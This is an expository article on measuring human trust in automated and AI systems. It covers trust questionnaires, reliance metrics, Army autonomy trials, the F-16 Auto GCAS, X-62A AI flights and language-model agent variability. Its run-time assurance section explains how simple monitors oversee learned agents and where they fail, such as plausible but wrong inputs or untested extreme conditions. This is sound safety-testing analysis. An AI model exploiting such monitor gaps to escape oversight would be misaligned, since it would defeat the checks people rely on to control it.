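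The reviewers also noticed that the word groups behind the statements seemed to come from the ratings of trust between people. The groups do match the diagram with that label in the 1998 report. But the report's text describes the same groups as the results for machines, so the labels on two diagrams were probably swapped.

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found that the scale was skewed towards positive ratings. An average slightly above the midpoint of 4 is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system.

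### One score or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites because words' average ratings for trust and for distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. People linked words such as "honesty" closely to trust and not to distrust. But this correlation compares words, not people's attitudes to a machine. A supervisor can find a truck reliable and still be wary of it, because a rare failure could kill someone.

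Later researchers gave the finished questionnaire to people who had used or watched a system, then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, analysed 503 questionnaires from 91 people in six US Army experiments. The answers formed two groups, trust and distrust, with a correlation of about −0.56, or about −0.69 when they used only one questionnaire from each person. Both correlations were clearly weaker than the one between the words.

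The real link may be weaker still. Wright and colleagues discarded questionnaires as contradictory when most of the trust and distrust answers were the same. Some may have come from careless respondents, but others may have come from people who felt both trust and distrust.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, ran a much larger test with 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the answers much better than a single-factor model. On a standard measure of misfit, which should be below 0.06, the single-factor model scored 0.157 and the two-factor model 0.103. The two-factor model's score was still too high, although it met two other standards. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory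 factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, also found two factors in trust scales.

This doesn't prove that trust and distrust are separate feelings. All the distrust statements are worded negatively, and some people tend to agree with whatever they read. That habit alone could split the answers into two groups.

Reporting two scores is still safer, because a single score hides useful information. Someone who answers 6 to every statement averages 4.3 after the reversal, and someone who always answers 4 averages 4.0. The first may have strong reasons both to use the system and to watch it, while the second may have hardly any opinion.

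### Changing a validated questionnaire

Researchers often alter the wording of the Jian scale. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI use modified questionnaires, for example with "the system" replaced by "the artificial intelligence". They made a similar change themselves, but then tested the altered version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated survey.

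People can judge the same machine differently when it has a different name, so if one team asks about "the system" and another about "the AI", a difference in scores may come from the wording. Dropping statements from the questionnaire causes a similar problem, because an average of eight answers isn't comparable with an average of 12 answers.

Many researchers write their own questions instead, which makes comparisons even harder. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021) counted 30 separate trust scales, besides many single questions, according to McGrath, Lack and colleagues in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. McGrath and colleagues offer a tested three-statement version of the Jian scale for experiments in which the full 12 statements would interrupt the task too much.

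### TOAST

Words such as "deceptive" and "underhanded" suit a dishonest person better than a navigation program. A lecture summary in *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting* (2019) reports that operators disliked questionnaires that attributed intentions to simple machines, and that this led to poor data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that works for the Pentagon, therefore developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). It has nine statements, which people also rate from 1 to 7:

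| Understanding | Performance |
|---|---|
| I understand what the system should do. | The system helps me achieve my goals. |
| I understand the system's limitations. | The system performs consistently. |
| I understand the system's capabilities. | I am rarely surprised by how the system responds. |
| I understand how the system executes tasks. | I feel comfortable relying on the information that the system provided. |
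| | The system performs the way it should. |

Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated TOAST in 2020 with one military-affiliated sample and one civilian sample. In both, the answers grouped into the two intended factors, understanding and performance. Scores on these factors predicted scores on related measures. This is evidence that TOAST measures something coherent, but not that it predicts what people will do with a real system.

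The understanding score also depends on people recognising gaps in their own understanding. The Patriot tactical director whose order accidentally launched a missile in 2003 might sincerely have agreed with the statement "I understand what the system should do". Asking the director what the order would do in each mode would have tested understanding better.

### Measuring reliance

Operators' reliance on automation is easier to observe than their belief in it. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) lists measures for use in aviation. Testers can record whether operators follow the automation's recommendations, hand it tasks they could do themselves, or override it, and how quickly they respond to an alert.

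None of these counts shows whether the reliance was appropriate, so testers also need to know when the system was right. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and the supervisor accepts or rejects each one:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| System wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the supervisor accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right ones that the supervisor rejects:

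over-reliance = 12/20 = 60%

under-reliance = 4/80 = 5%

If the supervisor corrects every wrong recommendation they reject, but decides wrongly whenever they reject a correct one, the pair gets 76 + 8 = 84 cases right. Accepting every recommendation would give 80, so the supervisor adds a net four correct decisions despite missing most of the errors.

That gain depends on what happens after a rejection. Let *q* be the share of rejected wrong recommendations that the supervisor puts right, and *r* the share of rejected right ones for which the supervisor still reaches a correct answer. The number of correct decisions is then

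76 + 8*q* + 4*r*.

With *q* = 1 and *r* = 0, this gives 84. If the supervisor corrects only half of the rejected errors, the total falls to 80, so checking brings no improvement. If the supervisor always finds the correct answer after rejecting a recommendation, the total rises to 88.

The overall acceptance rate is a poor substitute for these figures. This supervisor accepted 88% of the recommendations, but someone who accepted 88% at random would on average accept about 70 right ones and 18 wrong ones. If they then corrected the roughly two errors among the recommendations they rejected, the pair would get only about 73 cases right. A person who approves every request from a software agent has an over-reliance of 100%, however good the agent is.

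Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The supervisor's 12 accepted errors and four rejected right answers would add up to 124 units of harm, compared with 200 for accepting everything. Rejecting everything would lose all 80 right answers but do only 80 units of harm, so switching this system off would be better. A pattern of acceptance that is useful in one job can therefore be dangerous in another.

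### Too few errors to judge

The over-reliance figure is much less certain than the under-reliance figure because it comes from only 20 cases. Even if the cases are independent, 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. For under-reliance, 4 out of 80 gives a range of about 1% to 12%.

Over-reliance is harder to measure in better systems because they make fewer errors. If a system is wrong in only 1% of cases, testers need about 2,000 recommendations to see 20 errors. They can plant errors to save time, but supervisors who see an error every few minutes will probably check more carefully than those who see one a month. The test would then underestimate over-reliance in normal service.

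People may also behave differently just because they are in an experiment. Tate describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors identify cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection rates in clinical practice. Some researchers attribute the difference to this effect. Testers can check for it by continuing to measure reliance once a system is in service, for instance by recording when pilots switch it off.

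### How to calculate calibration

To find out whether trust is calibrated, testers have to compare belief with trustworthiness under different conditions. Suppose the system in the example worked 50 cases by day and 50 at night, and was right in 48 of the daytime cases and 32 of the night-time ones. After using it, two supervisors estimate how often it is right:

| | By day | At night | Average |
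|---|---|---|---|
| System's actual accuracy | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| Supervisor A's estimate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Supervisor B's estimate | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| A's error | 16 points too low | 16 points too high | 0 |
| B's error | 6 points too low | 4 points too low | 5 points too low |

A's average is exactly right, but A trusts the system too little by day and too much at night, with an average error of 16 points per condition. B is better calibrated, with an average error of 5 points per condition, despite having a less accurate average. A tester who asked only for an overall estimate would wrongly rank A above B.

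This calculation needs people's beliefs about a system's performance to be in the same units as its actual performance. Scores from the Jian scale and TOAST aren't, because nobody has established what accuracy a score of 5.2 out of 7 should correspond to. They can show whether trust rises and falls with a system's trustworthiness, but not whether trust is at the right level. Asking people to estimate the system's accuracy directly can show that, although they may find it hard to express their beliefs as percentages.

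Trust scores reflect large differences in quality. In the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues, average trust was 4.57 for the chatbot that answered correctly and 2.00 for the one that made errors such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Supervisors of deployed systems usually face a harder problem, because a system that is right 95% of the time can look the same for weeks as one that is right 99% of the time.

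### Do trust scores predict behaviour?

The best evidence for the Jian scale links its scores to people's intentions to use a system. In one of the studies by McGrath and colleagues, 270 people read a short story about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Those with higher trust scores were more willing to use the system. A statistical model that included trust explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions, and trust was the only significant predictor. But people rated their trust and their intentions in one sitting, and the system was imaginary, so the strong link may partly reflect a wish to be consistent.

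Researchers have had less success with real choices. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, asked 294 people recruited online to sort pictures of full cartridges and empty casings. Participants could sort the pictures themselves or leave the task to a program called Helper, which was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% for the rest. At first they decided case by case. Later they decided for four cases at once, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake.

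After the first stage, TOAST scores fell among people with the poor Helper and hardly changed among those with the good one, as expected if trust follows performance. After the second stage, scores fell in both groups, although neither Helper had become less accurate. Porter and Fealing suggest that losing control over individual cases may have caused this second drop. A trust score may therefore fall because people have to use a system differently, even if the system performs as well as before.

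Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how steeply each person's preference for manual sorting rose with the penalty. The final TOAST scores had almost no correlation with this slope (−0.03), and with 294 people, anything more than a weak link is unlikely. This shows that TOAST did not predict people's sensitivity to the stakes. It does not show whether TOAST predicted how much they relied on Helper, because someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero.

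Three months earlier, Porter and Fealing had recommended TOAST for anyone using any system, including to predict when operators would misuse or neglect the system. Their experiment doesn't support using TOAST to make that prediction.

Ranes and colleagues measured reliance more directly. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four simulated flying sessions of about five minutes, in which they managed four tasks at once. They could switch on automation for any task, and it was 70% reliable in two sessions and 90% reliable in the other two. After each session, the aviators filled in the Jian scale.

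The aviators' trust scores did not predict how long they left the automation on. Task type and workload mattered more. Aviators were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management than communications, and more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when they were busy. Ranes and colleagues use the term "belief-behavior gap" for the difference between what people report and what they do.

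With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real link, because a simple correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Ranes and colleagues also used the single trust score, which may have hidden separate effects of trust and distrust.

More worrying for a tester, the aviators used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. They may not have noticed the difference in five minutes, or they may have needed help too badly to care. Either way, the testers could see without a questionnaire that the aviators' reliance did not follow the system's trustworthiness.

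These experiments show that testers can't substitute a trust score for observing what people do. They do not show that trust is irrelevant to behaviour, since a supervisor who distrusts a system may still use it when there is no time to do the job any other way.

### The Army's armaments experiments

In 2023, the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop better methods. It gave the US Army's Armaments Center the task of measuring soldiers' trust in armed autonomous systems. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry:

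| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Planned two operations without robots, then with the robots expected by 2030 and by 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems in use, handled them and heard explanations of failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and an armed four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Used real systems against opponents over three weeks, with simulated munitions |
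| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live-fire event | 24 | Dropped training rounds from drones (18 soldiers) or practised shooting with a four-legged robot (6 soldiers) |

The soldiers filled in trust questionnaires at every event, usually several times. In the force-on-force exercise, they answered before and after training, after the platoon missions and after the company missions. This let the researchers see whether trust changed when soldiers first used a system, or only when they used it under pressure.

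The researchers also recorded behaviour. They spent a month with the soldiers around the force-on-force exercise and put audio recorders on commanders and operators, and body cameras on operators. Recording commanders includes indirect users, whom a survey of operators would miss. The researchers then used the terrain from the table-top exercise and the mistakes from the first field exercise to build the virtual environment, where they measured performance and reliance.

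Mezzacappa and colleagues judged that general questionnaires missed what matters in battle, so they wrote their own with help from experienced soldiers at West Point, the US Army's academy. Soldiers compared the AI with a human "battle buddy" on tasks such as staying hidden, giving covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties.

The new questionnaire did not work as intended. A factor analysis of answers from at most 67 soldiers across three events produced four factors. The first concerned whether the system functioned and followed the mission plan, the second concerned whether it was dangerous or negligent, and the third concerned how it compared with a soldier. The fourth contained positive questions about trust but pointed in the negative direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing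 or asked two things at once.

The live-fire event came closest to a direct test of calibration. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups, and some groups' drones performed better than others. If trust was calibrated, it should have been higher in the groups with the better drones. But the event ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues treat the broken drones as important evidence about trust, but they don't report how the scores changed.

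They were still collecting and analysing the data when they published, and they report no trust scores, reliance rates or comparison between the two. The experiments so far are a good way to gather evidence from realistic use, but they do not show whether the soldiers' trust was calibrated. The events will also be hard to compare, because the soldiers, the weapons and parts of the questionnaire changed between them.

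### What a tester should report

Tate argues that "trust" is too vague to be a test result, because different people need different evidence. A commander who authorises a system needs justified confidence that it is trustworthy enough for a particular use. An operator needs to rely on it when it is likely to be right and check it when it isn't. Tate wants testers to support specific claims for each, instead of trying to "build in" trust.

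This is a good reason not to require developers to achieve a high trust score. They could do so with persuasive training or a friendlier display, even for a bad system, whose score they should want to be low.

Testers should report the system's performance under each condition alongside over-reliance and under-reliance, with the number of cases behind each figure. In the worked example, reporting only that the system was right in 80% of cases would omit the fact that its supervisor accepted most of its errors.

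Supervisors' beliefs then help explain their behaviour. If they accept wrong recommendations at night because they think the system works equally well in the dark, better training or a warning on the display may help. If they already know it is unreliable at night but have no time to check, they need more time or more staff, and trying to reduce their trust would not help.

For some indirect users, belief may be almost all that testers can measure. A commander who plans an attack around an uncrewed supply truck doesn't accept or reject its individual decisions. But a tester can ask the commander how likely the truck is to arrive within the hour, and compare the answer with the truck's record on similar routes.

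## Fighter aircraft: how pilots came to trust a system that takes the controls

The US Air Force has also studied how far F-16 pilots trust a system in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Auto GCAS takes the controls and pulls the fighter up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. The Air Force introduced it in September 2014. Since December 2022, machine-learned programs have also flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, including in mock dogfights. These programs changed almost daily, whereas Auto GCAS follows a fixed rule that engineers refined over decades.

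### Why warnings did not work

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a hard turn, lost their sense of which way is up or concentrated too long on a target. Such crashes accounted for a quarter of the Air Force's fighter losses over forty years, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012).

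The Air Force first tried lights and sounds that warned the pilot. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, so many came when the pilot already had the situation under control, and pilots learned to ignore them. An unconscious pilot could not respond to them. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Burns, whose team worked on the replacement, as saying that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite these systems. Griffin and colleagues add that extra training did not help either.

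### How Auto GCAS decides when to act

Auto GCAS repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level, then a pull-up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
2. It finds the aircraft's position on a digital map of terrain heights and selects the ground ahead. The selected area is usually a fan, which bends into the turn if the aircraft is turning.
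3. It divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain.
4. It compares the predicted path with this side view. If they do not touch, the pilot keeps control.
5. If they touch anywhere, it flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30° towards flat ground at 250 metres per second, so it loses 125 metres of height each second. If the roll takes one second, it uses up 125 metres. For a speed *v* and a dive angle *γ*, the pull-up then loses roughly

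(*v*²/*g*) × ln[(5 − cos *γ*)/4],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. This ignores changes in speed and the moment it takes to reach 5 g. Here it comes to 210 metres, so the whole recovery needs 335 metres. Auto GCAS can wait until the aircraft is almost that low because it needs no time to notice the danger. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at 585 metres.

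### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers ranked three requirements from highest to lowest priority. The system must do no harm, it must not impede the pilot's mission, and it must prevent collisions with the ground. A higher requirement overrides a lower one, so the system stays inactive when a recovery might damage the aircraft or obstruct the mission, even if that means failing to prevent a crash.

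Preventing collisions comes last among the system's priorities because, as the FAA VAIL project explains, pilots switch off any automatic system that constantly interferes with their flying. Suppose one version could prevent 98% of ground collisions but annoyed pilots so much that they switched it off for half their flying. It would prevent only about 49% of collisions. A version that could prevent only 90%, but that pilots always left on, would prevent far more.

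### Turning "do not impede" into a test

Testers must define what it means for a system to impede pilots before they can check whether it does. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team used time. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team measured the limit in flight. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

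The team used these flights to work out the earliest moment an automatic recovery could begin without pilots regarding it as a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the last one at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. If the budget were 1.5 seconds in the example above, a recovery that began above about 520 metres would fail the test as a nuisance, and so would the two-second warning. A recovery that began below 335 metres would fail because the aircraft would crash, and one that began between those heights would pass.

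This gave testers a way to judge whether the system had behaved correctly in every run. Lyons and colleagues report that a single equation roughly described the acceptable timing for all aircraft, because the predicted recovery path already accounts for how well each aircraft can manoeuvre. But pilots also pull up earlier in turbulence or poor visibility, so a limit measured in some conditions may not suit others.

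Air Combat Command reports that testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate for recoveries like those in the tests is below about one in 560. Griffin and colleagues write that the system proved able to prevent every past F-16 ground collision of this kind in which the landing gear was up. Lyons and colleagues write that it was designed to prevent up to 98% of past incidents. Neither figure covers new kinds of accident, including any the system itself might cause.

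### What squadron pilots thought of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California, and the pilots said that the lack of false alarms mattered most to their trust. They also liked the recovery manoeuvre, which resembled what they would have flown themselves, and two arrowheads on the display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches. These pilots knew the system unusually well, so their views were a poor guide to those of ordinary squadron pilots.

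The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) therefore followed pilots after the system entered service. Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, lists planned visits to bases including Aviano in Italy and Kunsan and Osan in South Korea. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three yearly rounds of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots:

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust, as Lyons describes it |
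|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year, errors made pilots uncertain, and most knew little about how the system worked. Some units flew with it switched off. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, nevertheless found that pilots generally trusted it appropriately, partly because they blamed faults on the hardware. That is a sensible reason to keep trusting the design, but a failed recovery is just as dangerous when a bad sensor causes it.

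News of rescues changed pilots' minds more than anything else. Lyons calls the video-recorded rescue of a student pilot the tipping point in the second year. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a video in which a student passes out during a hard manoeuvre and his F-16 dives towards the ground. The system rolls the aircraft level and starts to pull up, then the student wakes and pulls harder. In the third year, the rescue of a student and an instructor together convinced many of the remaining doubters.

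About two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation by then, so much of their trust must have come from videos, colleagues' stories and training. A video is good evidence that the system can save an unconscious pilot, but does not show how often it fails or interferes. Success stories had also encouraged Patriot crews to rely on their automatic mode, with fatal results. F-16 pilots were better able than Patriot crews to learn their system's limits, because they could override it and, in training, used a related function to start the recovery manoeuvre themselves.

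Unneeded activations remained a concern, and in the second year pilots increasingly complained about a new kind of nuisance. This suggests that the test flights had not covered everything pilots would meet in service. Trust kept rising anyway. By the third year a fix was on its way, and pilots could predict when the problem would occur and do something about it, which suggests that an occasional nuisance damages trust less if pilots understand it. Before the study, people knew little about activations outside tests. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* describes how Lyons's team reported interference to those responsible for the system.

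The rise in trust is probably real, but the study cannot show what caused it, because rescues, better training and growing experience all came at the same time. The number of pilots surveyed also fell by almost half. Trust would seem to rise if sceptics were more likely to stop answering, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground than before. By the third year, pilots were using them in training and operations for strafing (attacking ground targets with the aircraft's gun). The designers had assumed that pilots would fly just as they did without the system. The use in strafing does not prove that pilots took greater risks, but testers would have to keep checking that assumption after a system enters service.

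### Counting the rescues

When Lockheed Martin announced that it would fit Auto GCAS to Israeli F-16s, the head of its Israeli business credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) had already reported that it saved more people, 15, along with 11 F-16s. The article said the Air Force Safety Center also credited the system with saving three F-22s, a different type of fighter, but Lockheed Martin considered only one of these a definite save.

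The totals differ partly because someone has to judge whether the pilot would have recovered in time without the system. That is easy if the pilot was unconscious, but harder if the pilot was disoriented. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes a June 2020 case in which an F-22 pilot reportedly became disoriented while flying on instruments. The totals also leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so none of them is a success rate.

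### Dogfights with a new program each morning

Software can fly the X-62A, which can also imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to test agents trained by machine learning to dogfight. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first flights, though the agents behaved somewhat differently than in simulation.

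According to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the X-62A made 21 test flights in three periods between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of code during that time. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes them updating the software overnight and flying it the next morning.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with the aircraft approaching nose to nose. The Washington Times (2024) reports that neither DARPA nor AFRL said who won. In an earlier simulated contest, an agent had beaten a human pilot five times out of five, but nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. That result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would perform under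 those rules in a real aircraft.

The flights are better evidence for the precautions than for the agents, although Edwards Air Force Base presented them as proof that non-deterministic AI can be used safely in aerospace. If a new version makes one flight without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 95%, which is too high to be useful. Even if all 21 flights had used the same program and none had failed, the limit would still be about 13%.

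One precaution was to keep two human pilots on board who could take over. Flying reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, too little time for a person to notice a mistake, take the controls and turn away. The safety pilots therefore had to take over well before the aircraft got that close, or rely on the agent to keep its distance.

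In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft while an agent controlled it (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight showed that he was willing to rely on the agent and its safety pilot together, but not how much he trusted the agent alone.

### Watching where pilots look

DARPA also wanted to know whether pilots would trust an agent enough to let it fly while they managed the wider battle. Researchers measured this separately from the dogfights. Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa. Defence Connect also reports an experiment in simulators and plans for more trust flights in the X-62A.

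*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), a later study partly funded by ACE, recorded pilots' eye movements, head position, workload, trust and performance on other combat tasks. The aircraft flew real combat manoeuvres, but the agents only appeared to be in control. Performance and trust rose and workload fell when pilots had a system that helped them divide their attention.

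Eye tracking is useful even if an agent makes too few mistakes for testers to measure over-reliance, because a camera can record, second by second, whether the pilot is checking the agent. If a pilot watches the agent 30% of the time both in gentle turns and when another aircraft is close, the pilot is not watching more when the risk is higher, and testers would want to know that before anything goes wrong.

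Eye movements are still hard to interpret. A pilot may look away because they trust the agent, or because another task is urgent. They can also look at a warning without taking it in. The rise in trust was an improvement only if pilots had trusted the agent too little before.

### From simulated to live sensors

Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that an agent on the X-62A evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile in late 2025. Testers can practise the escape safely with a simulated missile, but they cannot learn from it whether the aircraft would detect a real one.

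In the HAVE HEAT tests of April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor, which detects an aircraft's heat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data (DefenseScoop, 2026). Real sensor data made the test harder because they are noisy and incomplete. But even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%, and the T-38 was the only type of target. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that a safety pilot was still on board.

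The Air Force has also begun flying and testing other F-16s that agents can control, as Stassis (2026) reported in July in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*. Several aircraft can collect evidence faster than one if the software stays the same for long enough.

### Run-time assurance

Testers cannot cover everything a learned agent might do, even with more aircraft or more flights. Run-time assurance reduces how much they have to cover. A simple, well-tested monitor checks what a complex controller is doing and, at a set limit, hands control to an equally simple backup.

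Auto GCAS works this way, with the pilot as the complex controller and the automatic pull-up as the backup. Griffin and colleagues write that engineers first developed it in the mid-1980s as a backup for another automatic system, an experimental attack system that they wanted to test safely on an F-16.

The monitor must act while the backup can still recover the aircraft, so each check has to account for the worst position the aircraft could reach before the next check. If the backup could still recover from there, the complex controller can stay in control. In the dive example, the aircraft loses 12.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so a monitor that checks ten times a second has to act by about 348 metres instead of 335. It would have to act even earlier if the controller could steepen the dive in that time.

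In HAVE HOLIDAYS, another test series that April, the X-62A carried an agent from an outside supplier. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the series also tested improved safety rules to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users. Such rules are especially useful when testers did not write the agent and cannot easily find out how it makes decisions.

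Run-time assurance can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose an agent flies too low on one flight in 100, and the monitor and backup fail to save the aircraft in one of every 1,000 such cases. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft will hit the ground on one flight in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 300,000 flights without a crash. Testing the parts separately would take 300 flights in which the agent stayed above the limit and 3,000 successful recoveries, many of which could be simulated.

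The evidence about the monitor remains useful when engineers change the agent overnight. Even if testers assumed that the new agent would fly too low on every flight, the 3,000 recoveries would still support a crash rate below one in 1,000 flights. This matters on an aircraft like the X-62A, where AFRL says engineers could switch between programs in minutes.

The savings depend on the monitor's tests having covered the ways in which the agent breaks the limit. Human pilots who pass out usually do so in familiar kinds of manoeuvre. A learned agent might reach the limit upside down, in a spin or at a speed that no pilot would choose. Testers therefore need to try the monitor from many extreme starting conditions, including ones that would seem pointless to test for a human pilot.

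### What the monitor leaves untested

A monitor can fail if its information is wrong. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a database of terrain heights. Griffin and colleagues describe separate checks on the health of the system's components, which prevent a recovery if it might be unsafe. This avoids a false pull-up but leaves the pilot unprotected. The checks may not catch information that is wrong but plausible. For example, if the database leaves out a new radio mast, the aircraft could fly into it while every component is working normally. Testers therefore need to corrupt the monitor's inputs as well as disconnect them.

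Needless takeovers need their own tests, and they are likely to outnumber useful ones. By 2016, more than 600 F-16s had Auto GCAS. If each flew 300 hours a year, the figure Griffin and colleagues use in their forecasts, 600 aircraft would fly 180,000 hours a year. The system has saved about one F-16 a year. If it also made one needless recovery every 10,000 hours, pilots would experience about 18 needless recoveries for every aircraft saved.

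Some needless takeovers are dangerous. A sudden pull-up could send an aircraft into another flying just above it, which may be why some units switched Auto GCAS off for formation flights. Lockheed Martin and the government have developed a second system to prevent collisions between aircraft, and a version that combines the two. Tests of such a combination have to include situations where avoiding the ground would mean turning towards another aircraft, because two systems that work correctly on their own can still trigger opposite manoeuvres.

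Finally, many failures don't break any limit. An agent could stay at a safe height and distance throughout a dogfight and still lose. In a test like HAVE HEAT, it could intercept the wrong aircraft while staying within every limit. To prevent that, the monitor would have to identify the right target itself, which would require much of the complexity that makes the agent hard to test.

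## Language-model agents: the same task, different outcomes

A language-model agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer by having a language model choose each step. To fix a bug, for example, the agent might read a file, edit it and run the project's tests. Flying the X-62A requires an aircraft, a crew and a test range, but a tester can run an agent on the same task a hundred times overnight and so measure directly how much its behaviour varies.

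### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If an agent's next word has a 60% chance of being "edit" and a 40% chance of being "search", two runs that have been identical so far will diverge at that word 48% of the time.

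Developers can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the program always takes the most probable token. Even then, runs on a shared server often differ, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, because it rounds away each 0.4, but to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A server handles many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. The difference is normally tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the program chooses.

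*Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which tested models on two-option questions with made-up words, reports that cloud-hosted models varied between runs even at temperature zero. In the basic version of the test, GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times on only 32% to 36% of items, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. Rounding cannot explain most of this variation. A model that the researchers ran on their own machine, without random sampling, gave the same answer every time on only 49% to 58% of items, so something else probably differed between the runs.

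Small differences matter more in an agent than in a chatbot because each step affects the next. If an agent makes 50 choices and has a 1% chance of leaving its usual course at each, about 39% of runs will leave it at least once. From then on, the agent reads different files and gets different results. On long tasks, the record of the work can become too long for the model to take in, so the program has the model summarise it and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. A wrong guess in the summary can then look like an established fact for the rest of the run.

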